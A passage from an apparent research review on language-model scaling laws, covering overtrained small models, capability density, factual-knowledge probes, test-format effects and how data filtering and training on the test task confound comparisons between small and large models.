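Huang and colleagues argue that the loss falls faster with size under unlimited data (exponent 0.46) than under compute-optimal training (exponent 0.34). But the two exponents are equal in the formula, because at the compute optimum the data term stays a fixed multiple of the size term, so both shrink as N^−0.34. The conclusion still holds, since the size term alone keeps a sufficiently small model behind, and the definitions don't depend on the exponents.

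More seriously, the ceiling may not exist in practice. No one has trained a model on unlimited data, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law may not hold as data grows without limit. They support the ceiling with separate training experiments. The ceiling also applies only to a fixed training setup, so better text or later training on particular tasks could take a small model past it.

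### Outside the range of the experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with up to about 16 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. GPT-3 has about ten times as many parameters as the largest of these models, and the 8-billion-parameter model in the example would be trained on five times as many tokens as the maximum they used. The example therefore extrapolates the formula to a higher parameter count for GPT-3 and to more training tokens for the small model.

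For overtrained models, the best test of such a stretch comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, at ratios of 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They simplified the formula by setting α equal to β, and rewrote it in terms of compute C and the ratio M of tokens to parameters:

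L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η)·C^−η

Here η is half of α, and a and b are constants. A higher ratio M changes the factor in brackets but not the exponent η. On a logarithmic plot of loss minus E against compute, models with different ratios should therefore fall on parallel lines, and they did.

Gadre and colleagues then fitted the formula to just five small runs. Four used 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth, with an 11-million-parameter model, used 320. They used the fitted formula to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter. Training that model took over 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined.

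Two later studies found similar regularity. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a constant exponent under overtraining for xLSTM, a non-transformer design. *InfoLaw* (2026) uses a formula that also accounts for the quality and repetition of the training text. The paper fits this formula to less heavily overtrained models, then predicts the results of a series of runs that includes a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 640 billion tokens.

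These results make it reasonable to use the formula at a few hundred tokens per parameter. They don't cover the thousands of tokens per parameter that developers now use for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the largest overtrained model tested had 1.4 billion parameters.

A formula can also mislead if it is fitted to runs that are too similar. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examined fits to models that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Because parameters and tokens rise together in these models, the fit can barely separate their effects, and it extrapolates badly to other ratios. In experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, fits to runs with varied ratios predicted new runs better 97.3% of the time. The Chinchilla runs did vary the ratio, so this problem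 affects them less. It would affect anyone who applied a formula fitted at 20 tokens per parameter to an overtrained model.

Even a varied set of runs may be consistent with a wide range of answers. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted scaling formulas in the usual way to four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Meta's runs for Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well. When these alternatives were extrapolated to 300 times the largest run's compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey concluding that estimates of such formulas are hard to reproduce and that those based on small models are unreliable.

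This is compatible with the success of Gadre and colleagues, because predicting a loss is much easier than predicting how many tokens a model needs to reach it. In the GPT-3 example with the published constants, a 1% error in the target loss changes the estimate from 2.6 trillion tokens to 1.6 trillion or 4.5 trillion, depending on the direction of the error. A researcher who needs a matched pair can therefore use the formula to choose candidates, but still has to measure their losses.

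### Equal loss and equal performance

Matching models by loss makes sense only if models with the same loss perform similarly on tasks. The main evidence that they do comes from the three models of Du and colleagues. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 3 trillion tokens (about 2,000 per parameter), the 6-billion model on 3 trillion (about 500), and the 32-billion model on 2.5 trillion (about 78). All three used the same corpus, with four parts English to one part Chinese. Du and colleagues tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 task sets, six in each language.

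Plotted against loss, the scores of all three models fell on a single curve for each task set. At a loss of about 2.00, for example, two of the models had indistinguishable scores on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA and −0.804 on MMLU.

The correlation is weaker on MMLU because scores there stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The same happened on the Chinese exam set C-Eval and on mathematical word problems in both languages, while scores on eight other task sets improved steadily from the start. The threshold was about the same for all three model sizes. Du and colleagues also found it in the probability that the models gave to the correct answer on MMLU and C-Eval. A matched pair with a loss above this threshold would have equal scores on these four sets because both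 models were guessing.

The value of 2.2 belongs to this corpus and tokenizer. Comparing it with the 2.00 estimated for GPT-3 would be a mistake.

Du and colleagues also took losses and scores from the charts in the original LLaMA paper and found that most of the points followed a common curve. The exception was LLaMA-65B in the first tenth of its training, when it did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suggested that smoothing in the original charts distorted the early points, but couldn't check this without the checkpoints.

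Gadre and colleagues found a more general relation, in which the average error over 17 tasks falls along a smooth curve as loss decreases. They used it to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point. Individual tasks were harder to predict, and the relation holds only among models trained on the same data.

The single curve in Du and colleagues' results is good evidence, although they judged the overlap mostly by eye and set no limit on how large a difference could be. It also covers only losses that the small model can reach. The 32-billion-parameter model reached those losses early in training, so the matches pair a heavily trained small model with a lightly trained large one. The result is more relevant to the planned comparison because that comparison is similar, pairing an overtrained model with an old large one.

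### Equal loss and different internals

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about performance. In the experiments with artificial text described earlier, their larger models were more capable than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Models with a fixed architecture also kept improving on downstream tasks after their loss had levelled off. If this happened in ordinary language models, models matched on loss would still differ in capability.

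Du and colleagues reply that the result applies only near the minimum possible loss, E, in what Liu and colleagues call the saturation regime, and not to ordinary language models. An overtrained small model's loss is still well above E, though it may be near the lowest that a model of its size can reach. By the published constants, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text would remain 0.17 nats above E.

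The two studies also tested their models differently. Du and colleagues prompted their models and scored the answers, while Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on each task or trained a simple classifier on their hidden states. Fine-tuning might reveal differences that prompting doesn't.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took checkpoints of three OpenLLaMA models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and trained each one further on MMLU questions or on English mathematical word problems. The extra training raised weaker checkpoints above guessing, and it helped models of different sizes by a similar amount when their pre-training losses were equal. Outside the saturation regime, models with equal loss therefore seem to perform similarly even after further training. However, the largest model was only about four times the size of the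 smallest, and two task sets are a small sample.

Models with the same loss can still differ inside, because loss depends only on the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, and many different sets of weights can produce the same probabilities. Liu and colleagues point out that a large model can reproduce a small one exactly, with the same loss and performance, if some of its weights are copies of the small model's and the rest are zeros. In their experiments, training could have found this solution for the large models, but it found one that performed better.

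Another comparison used an imaginary model whose hidden states contain only the correct probability of each word, which gives it the lowest possible loss. A simple classifier trained on those probabilities did worse on later tasks than one trained on a real model's hidden states. The real model's hidden states therefore held useful information in a more accessible form than its outputs did.

Models with the same loss differed in measured flatness, and the flatter ones tended to do better on downstream tasks, including when the architecture was the same. These differences appeared near saturation, but one clear case is enough to show that equal loss does not guarantee equal internal properties. Du and colleagues and Snell and colleagues compared task scores and did not examine hidden states, so their evidence doesn't conflict with this.

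The loss formula gives a further reason to expect differences in ordinary models. In the worked example, GPT-3 and the 8-billion-parameter model both have a loss 0.31 nats above E. For GPT-3, 0.06 of this comes from its size and 0.25 from its short training. For the small model, 0.17 comes from its size and 0.14 from its training. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the small model's size still adds 0.17 but its training adds only 0.02, so it has almost no unused capacity, while GPT-3 has plenty. An internal property that depends on how fully a model uses its parameters could easily differ between the two, even if they made equally good predictions.

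## Which abilities small models match and which they do not

Researchers who compare released models usually have to match them on benchmark scores, because the models were trained on different text. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal, since a recent small model can equal a much larger, older one on mathematics or coding and still store far fewer facts.

### Some recent small models

The table lists six small models from 2024. The training token counts for OLMo and Gemma come from Hu and Frank (2024), *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, and the count for Llama 3 comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), *Densing Law of LLMs*. Qwen2-0.5B is the extreme case mentioned earlier. Parameter counts are the rounded ones in the models' names.

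| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the Chinchilla ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 12 trillion | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 3 trillion | 3,000 | 150 |
| Gemma-2B | 2 billion | 2 trillion | 1,000 | 50 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 360 | 18 |
| Gemma-7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 94 |

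To learn which larger model a small one can match, researchers have to test both, because a high ratio doesn't show it. Xiao and colleagues report that with 35% of the parameters, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, did about as well as Mistral-7B, released four months earlier. Their team also developed MiniCPM, so an independent comparison would be better evidence.

The table leaves out distilled models, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which were trained to imitate Gemma-2-27B. Their token counts aren't comparable with the others, because a distilled model can learn from the larger model's probabilities for many possible next tokens, while an ordinary model learns only which token came next. Llama-3.2-1B and 3B are even less suitable for a matched pair, because Meta made them by pruning Llama-3.1-8B (removing some of its weights) and then distilling. If one of them shares an internal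 property with larger models, that property may be inherited from the model it was pruned from.

### Capability density

Xiao and colleagues put small and large models on one scale with a measure called capability density. It is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score, divided by the number the model actually has:

ρ = N̂(S) / N

Here S is the model's score, N is its parameter count, and N̂(S) is its effective parameter count. If a 4-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would, its effective parameter count is 12 billion and its density is 3.

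Xiao and colleagues estimate a model's effective parameter count from two fitted curves, because they don't have a reference model of every size. For the first curve, they trained reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured each model's loss on the answers to benchmark questions, including written-out reasoning steps, and fitted a formula with a size term and a data term, much like the Chinchilla formula. The second curve converts loss into a benchmark score. It uses stronger models, with half a billion to tens of billions of parameters, because the reference models scored no better than guessing on most of the benchmarks. To find a new model's effective count, the researchers use the curves in reverse, going from score to loss and then from loss to size.

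The last step requires assuming a number of training tokens, because a reference model of any given size does better with more text. Xiao and colleagues fixed this number at 1 trillion. A model trained on much more than that can therefore have a high density without better data or a better recipe.

The Chinchilla loss formula gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. With the published constants, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the same loss as an 82-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, which is a density of about 10. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues instead give a 23-billion-parameter model and a density of about 3. The highest densities that Xiao and colleagues report, for Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, are also about 3. The comparison is loose because the formula predicts loss on general text, but long training alone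 could plausibly account for densities this high.

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models that had not been instruction-tuned and plotted it against release date. The first LLaMA models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. The highest density grew exponentially, doubling about every 3.3 months, a trend the researchers called the densing law. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, that version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls about elevenfold in a year.

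The trend describes the best model at each date, so it is weak evidence about typical small models. It is also based on five benchmarks. Two test coding, one tests mathematics, one tests logical reasoning, and only MMLU tests much knowledge. The scores come from the developers' own reports where possible, and some developers may have trained on similar questions. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, add that the reference models are tiny and that the trend might just reflect developers spending more and more compute on small models.

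Distillation doesn't seem to drive the trend. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger models they came from, and only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its original. They suspect the other compressed models had too little training.

### Measuring stored facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested whether factual knowledge follows the same trend. He posted the paper in April 2026 and later revised it in response to criticism. The figures here are from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

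The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to very obscure facts. One first-tier question is "What is the capital of Norway?", and one fifth-tier question is when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810). GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one item connected with their work, such as a paper or a co-author. The remaining 97 are mostly handwritten.

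Li used six "landmark" models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort questions into seven tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier contains the questions that no landmark could answer. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, assuming they were ambiguous. A later check removed 89 more, mostly because several people or places shared a name. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. Wrong answers and refusals count as zero, and researcher questions allow half credit.

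Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variance. Size here includes all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Among these models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variance in score and the number used for each token only 41%, which suggests that facts are spread over all the weights.

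To look for a trend over time, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted this equation:

score = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀(N) + β₂ · months

Here β₂ is the monthly gain at a fixed size. If effective size doubles every 3.5 months, as the density trend implies, its logarithm rises by log₁₀(2)/3.5, or 0.086, each month. Multiplying this by β₁, which was 0.149, gives a predicted gain of about 0.0129 a month, or 15 percentage points a year. The observed gain was 0.0013 a month (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to 0.0033), or 1.6 points a year. Li concludes that factual capacity does not compress.

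The confidence interval clearly excludes the predicted gain but doesn't rule out a smaller one. A doubling in size adds 0.149 × 0.301, or about 0.045, to the score. The observed gain would therefore equal a doubling of effective size every 35 months, and the top of the interval would equal one every 14 months. At the observed rate for facts, it would take nearly ten years of progress for a 7-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with about a year under the density trend.

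Li then fitted the same kind of equation to developers' published scores on four common benchmarks. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with more emphasis on reasoning, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions.

| Test | Open models | Variance explained by size | Monthly gain at fixed size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 |
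| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 |
| Li's questions | 93 | 91% | 0.09 |

(The last figure differs from the 0.13 points above because this fit used a slightly different set of models.)

Small models have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. At a fixed size, models gained about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and 7 on MMLU, but less than half a point on SimpleQA. MMLU falls in between, which makes sense because its questions mix recall with reasoning. The SimpleQA result rests on only ten models, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it agrees with Li's result, and the SimpleQA questions were written independently of his landmark models.

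### Why facts take up space

A model that has learned the rule for addition doesn't need to store the sum of every pair of numbers, and a better training method might help a model learn that rule with fewer parameters. Most facts can't be worked out from a rule. For example, no other information about Eliot, Maine, would let a model calculate that the town dates from 1810.

Background knowledge might only narrow a town's founding date to some time between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 500 possible years. Choosing one of 500 equally likely years takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits. Li cites estimates that transformers can store 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits each, a billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million founding years, even if they stored nothing else.

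This argument limits the total number of facts a model can store, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model misses a particular one. The answers in Li's test would total perhaps a few tens of thousands of bits, and a developer could easily teach them all to a very small model. Small models score badly because their developers trained them on ordinary text, in which these facts are rare and must share the model's limited capacity with everything else. This fits the threshold for rare features that Huang and colleagues described.

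Li's own results suggest that frequency matters a lot. For the 78 Wikidata questions where he had page-view counts, the share of models that answered correctly had a correlation of 0.77 with the logarithm of views of the subject's English Wikipedia page. Models also gave the founding years of journals more accurately than the journals' prominence would suggest, and those of towns less accurately. Li's explanation is that bibliographies constantly repeat the details of journals, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

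There are two possible reasons why factual scores have hardly improved at a given size. Models may have no room for more facts, or recent training text may not contain obscure facts any more often than older text did. Li favours the first, but notes that if newer models need fewer parameters for reasoning, this could free some for facts, and factual scores should then have risen. Perhaps few parameters were freed, or developers used them for something other than obscure facts. The regression can't distinguish these explanations because it includes release date but not the amount or kind of training text. Adding the number of training tokens would at least show whether overtraining itself raises factual scores.

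### Does the result hold up?

Sturb and LawrenceC re-analysed the April version of the study and found serious faults. Under that version's published scoring rules, wrong answers lost points and a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code changed negative tier scores to zero, which helped small models that guessed a lot. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers. Li replied that his AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before he posted them.

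These faults matter most for the study's best-known results, its estimates of how large closed models are. After corrections, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and the reviewers don't trust the new figure either.

The result about time holds up much better. In the April version, the monthly change was −0.0010, compared with a predicted gain of 0.0117. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the regression with adjustments for developer and model family, without the open landmark models, and with and without the zero floor, and the monthly change always stayed within 0.004 of zero. They add that Li has shown only that the density trend fails for his questions, since Xiao and colleagues never meant the trend to describe factual recall.

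Refusals probably don't explain why the open models showed no gain in knowledge. They could have hidden a gain if the open models, like some newer models, had begun declining to answer when unsure, because the revised scoring counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 51% and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 73%, but the newer model refused 85% of fifth-tier questions and the older one only 15%. However, the April version penalised wrong answers, which favours models that refuse when unsure, and its scores showed no gain either.

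Li's selection of questions is a bigger concern. A question entered one of the middle tiers only if a larger landmark model knew the answer and a smaller one didn't, and Li discarded questions that showed the opposite pattern. This favours facts on which size makes a difference, so the 91% is probably somewhat inflated. Leaving the landmark models out of the regression doesn't solve this, because the questions stay the same. A fairer test would choose questions without looking at any model's answers.

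Even on these questions, models of the same size can score very differently. Estimating size from score with Li's equation puts Llama 3.1 70B at about four times its real size and several small Qwen models at only 0.3 to 0.4 times theirs. Some of this difference is noise, and post-training may account for more of it, but size clearly doesn't determine factual knowledge by itself.

### What a test format can hide

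Li's questions require a model to write out an answer, and a model may have an ability that its written answers don't show. Developmental psychologists have long had the same problem with children, who may fail a task because they didn't understand the question or couldn't hold all of it in mind. They call such extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank tested whether task demands affect weaker language models more than stronger ones.

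They used two pairs of test formats. In the first, a model either wrote an answer or, in the easier version, the researchers checked which of several given answers it considered most probable. They used this pair for number patterns and for trick questions such as this one: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? (The tempting answer is $3, but the correct one is $1.50.)

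The second pair of formats tested knowledge of language. The researchers either asked a model which of two sentences was more grammatical or compared the probabilities it gave to each. They tested how well models predicted the last word of a passage in much the same way.

Hu and Frank ran these tests on 13 models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between the easy and the demanding format was generally smaller in larger models. This trend was statistically significant for number patterns, grammar and word prediction, but not for the trick questions, on which larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. On grammar, though, the gap hardly changed with size in the Pythia and OLMo families, whose models did little better than guessing when asked directly. The gap also shrank during the training of OLMo-7B in both tasks the researchers tracked.

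Part of the gap on number patterns may come from guessing. A model that can't do the task will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it without one, so the easy format gives a higher score even when the model has no hidden ability. Guessing can't explain the grammar result in the same way, since both formats offer two choices, but that result was less certain (p = 0.046).

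An overtrained small model's long training seems to reduce the gap between formats, but its small size seems to increase it. Hu and Frank varied size and training time separately, so their results don't show which effect is stronger. A small model could equal a large one on multiple-choice questions but fall behind when both have to write their answers. A researcher should therefore check that a matched pair performs equally well in both formats, particularly if measuring the property involves prompting the models.

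Task demands may also have lowered the small models' scores on Li's test. Some evidence suggests that written answers understate what a model has stored. Li compared 30 pairs in which the same or a closely related model answered with and without writing out its reasoning first. The reasoning added only 2.3 points on average, but it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the sixth tier from 16.5% to 46.4%. Reasoning can't add facts to the weights, so the model must have stored many facts that it failed to recall, or could only narrow down, when answering directly. A multiple-choice version of Li's test would show how much of the difference between small and large models comes from recall.

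### Matched on reasoning, unmatched on knowledge

Suppose a new 7-billion-parameter model and an old 70-billion-parameter one get the same score on a mathematics test. Li's regression predicts that the larger model would still score about 15 points higher on his factual questions. A researcher who measures an internal property in both is therefore comparing models with equal mathematical ability but different sizes and different amounts of knowledge.

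This doesn't matter much for a property that has nothing to do with facts. But Li cites work showing that the feed-forward layers, the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately, act as a kind of lookup table for facts. Suppose the property is the number of distinct subjects these layers respond to. If the number is higher in the large model than in the small one, we would attribute the property to size, according to the earlier table of predictions, because the two models are equally capable. But the number could instead depend on how many facts each model knows, in which case the layers of a large model that had learned few facts might respond to no more subjects than those of the small one.

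Matching the pair on factual knowledge instead would solve this, but overtraining is a poor way to get such a pair, because newer models store hardly any more facts than older ones of the same size despite far longer training. The very large models of 2020 to 2022 may be an exception, but Li's data start in September 2023 and don't include them. Those models had far less training text for their size, possibly too little to fill their parameters with facts, so an overtrained small model might match one of them on knowledge as well as reasoning. Testing this would require an old model with public weights, such as OPT-175B.

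Comparing two models with 7 billion parameters and clearly different factual scores would show whether the property changes with knowledge when size stays fixed, although their training would differ too. A researcher could also train a small model with extra repetitions of a chosen set of facts and then measure the property only on those facts. The small model would then match a large one on the facts being measured, even if it knew less overall.

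## Data quality and training recipe as rival explanations

Researchers could use Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B as a capability-matched pair, but the models differ in more than size and token count. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that the two perform about equally well. By the 6 × N × D estimate, Meta used 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens, and 8.4 × 10²³ to train the larger one on 2 trillion. Both have public weights, so researchers can compare their hidden states. However, Meta released the models nine months apart and changed other parts of the training too. For example, it chose Llama 3's mixture of training text by testing candidate mixtures on benchmarks.

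Changes like these can directly produce or suppress an internal property, as in the earlier outlier ratio example. They can also raise the small model's score on the matching test more than its ability on other tasks. The small model is then less capable than its score suggests, so a property that follows capability will seem to follow size.

### What filtered text is worth

The clearest evidence on filtering comes from experiments that fix model size and token count. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, describes a filter that favours web documents resembling benchmark questions. The researchers compared training questions from ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, with a sample of 10 million documents. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the documents closest to any one question, ran it on the whole collection, and kept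 the top-scoring 10% of tokens. They trained over 500 models to compare this filter with others.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of unfiltered text averaged 56.0% on the ten benchmarks, and one trained on the same amount of selected text averaged 62.3%. Training on ten times as much unfiltered text raised the average to 63.3%. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the token count, a model would need about 1 trillion unfiltered tokens to reach 62.3%, roughly seven times the number of selected tokens. It would need somewhat fewer if the gains taper off.

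This is the idea behind effective tokens, which express better text as a larger amount of ordinary text. In the loss formula, suppose that each selected token counts as q ordinary ones:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

Training a model with N parameters on D selected tokens takes 6ND operations. Matching it with ordinary text takes qD tokens and therefore 6N(qD) operations, or q times as many. The ratio stays the same if the developer picks the best model size for each budget. So q equals the factor by which better data reduces the compute needed for a given score, which the Apple researchers call the compute multiplier. They estimate that it is 4.7 for their filter compared with no filtering, and 1.8 to 2.8 compared with strong existing filters. A trillion selected tokens would then count as 4.7 trillion unfiltered ones.

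### Where the conversion fails

The average of 4.7 hides large differences between tasks. The table gives the multiplier for five of the ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Compute multiplier over no filtering |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | elementary science | 10.4 |
| PIQA | everyday physical sense | 9.5 |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 5.2 |
| WebQuestions | short factual questions | 2.8 |
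| WinoGrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 1.8 |

On some tasks, the selected text produced worse results than ordinary well-filtered text. After 1.4 trillion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 66.5% on the ten targeted benchmarks, against 64.8% for a model trained with an established filter. On 39 other benchmarks it scored 44.2%, against 46.3%. Filtering for a single benchmark had a larger effect. A model trained on text chosen for its similarity to HellaSwag scored 28.7% on MMLU, barely above guessing, while a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of MMLU-like text scored 53.0%.

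Developers who repeatedly adjust a data filter and check the results on benchmarks are indirectly fitting the training data to those benchmarks. A small model trained on filtered text is therefore likely to be weaker on other tasks than an older, larger model with the same benchmark scores. This biases the comparison towards size as the explanation. Matching models on tasks that few developers use would reduce the bias.

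Extra effective tokens also can't lower a small model's loss below the floor set by its size. Suppose that Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B had equal losses on some neutral text. With the published Chinchilla constants, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 61 trillion ordinary tokens to reach the larger model's predicted loss, so each of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have to count as about four (q ≈ 4), which is believable. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, no value of q is large enough, because the small model's size term alone (0.173) exceeds the large model's size and data terms combined (0.148). Better text would have to lower the size term itself, perhaps by leaving out material on which a small model would waste some of its parameters.

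The researcher can't estimate q by comparing the two models' training losses, because easier text gives a lower loss regardless of its quality. The Apple study measured loss on the benchmarks instead. q also describes only performance. A developer who reaches a given score with 1 trillion selected tokens instead of 4.7 trillion ordinary ones updates the weights far fewer times, which could matter for a property that builds up gradually during training.

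### Synthetic text, code, mathematics and repetition

Recent training collections contain a lot of text written by language models. Nemotron-CC, one of the two collections in the Apple study, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic, made by using a model to rephrase web documents. Without further filtering, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC scored 60.8% on MMLU, against 54.6% for the same model trained on the other collection, which was not rephrased. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, it scored lower, 71.5% against 74.3%. The collections also differ in how duplicates were removed, so rephrasing may not explain all of these differences. But if synthetic text helps more with exam questions than with ordinary prose, a small model trained on it will be worse at predicting prose than a larger model with the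 same MMLU score. A property that depends on modelling prose would then look like an effect of size.

Code seems to lower general scores. When the Apple researchers selected web documents resembling GitHub code, the ten-benchmark average fell from 56.0% to 52.3%. None of the ten benchmarks tests coding, and the study didn't examine it separately. A small model trained on a lot of code may therefore be more capable than its general scores imply. If the property were a mechanism for tracking nested brackets, it might well appear in a new small model because of the code, and a researcher who had matched the pair on general knowledge would credit it to capability. By contrast, selecting documents that resembled a set of computer-generated mathematics problems raised the average to 60.4%.

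Strict filtering also leads to repetition. The best tenth of Nemotron-CC is 630 billion tokens, so a developer who wanted to train on 15 trillion would have to go through it about 24 times. D counts repeats, but later passes add less new information, so the number of effective tokens is smaller than D. Repetition also gives a model more chances to memorise whole passages. If memorisation strengthens the property, a small model may have it because of the repeats, and the researcher may wrongly attribute it to capability.

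### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied the bias that comes from preparing models for the kind of test they will face, a practice they call training on the test task. A developer might include questions and answers in the pre-training text, or rewrite documents to look like them. This differs from cheating because the model need not see any of the actual test questions. The practice also affects base models, which have not yet been instruction-tuned. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo, for example, all included instruction data in pre-training.

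The researchers compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to report such practices, and fitted this equation:

score = r + a · max(0, log C − c) + θ · new

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, and c is the value of log compute at which scores start to rise. "New" is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the others, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

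They then trained every model on the same task data before testing it again. The data was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for multiple choice, and about 600,000 problems with solutions for mathematics. Each model went through its data three times. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage almost disappeared.

| Test | Gap between newer and older models, in points | After the same task training |
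|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Much of the gap came from the question format. Researchers usually score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. With this method the gaps were at most 1.2 points, but they rose above 11 when the researchers listed the options with letters, as in MMLU. When they tested MMLU without the list, its gap shrank to 0.8 points. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but don't seem to have had more knowledge for the same compute, which agrees with Li's finding that factual knowledge has barely improved at a given size.

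The researchers also created the advantage deliberately by training older models once on the task data. These models led untreated copies by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. A further round of task training for both groups cut both leads to 0.6 points.

The mathematics result is harder to interpret than the multiple-choice one. Training on 600,000 solved problems three times could easily teach a model some mathematics as well as the format. The newer models may have learned the same mathematics during pre-training, in which case their advantage on GSM8K was partly real. The small remaining gaps are not statistically significant, but this alone doesn't show that the two groups are equal.

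Comparisons of matched pairs are biased towards finding that the property follows size, because an overtrained small model with a 7-point advantage from the format will look as capable as an old large model that is actually stronger. Giving both models the same task training before the test used to match them removes most of this bias.

Task training also lowered the amount of compute at which abilities seemed to emerge, meaning the point where scores first rise above guessing. Among the older models, this point on MMLU was about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute of Pythia-6.9B. After training on 64,000 task examples, it fell by a factor of 23 to 5.6 × 10²⁰, close to the compute of Pythia-410M. A straight line fitted to score against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variance before this training and 95% after it, so little of the apparent jump remained. Two models that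 both score 25% on MMLU may therefore differ considerably in what they could do after brief task training. The low score of the early-stopped model in the four-model comparison may partly reflect a lack of training on the test format.

In the paper's 2024 version, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment takes a fair amount of training and that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable.

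### The adjustment by reinforcement learning

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) developed a version that needs only one example with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The model first trains on the single example. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and the training program rewards the most common answer without using the correct one.

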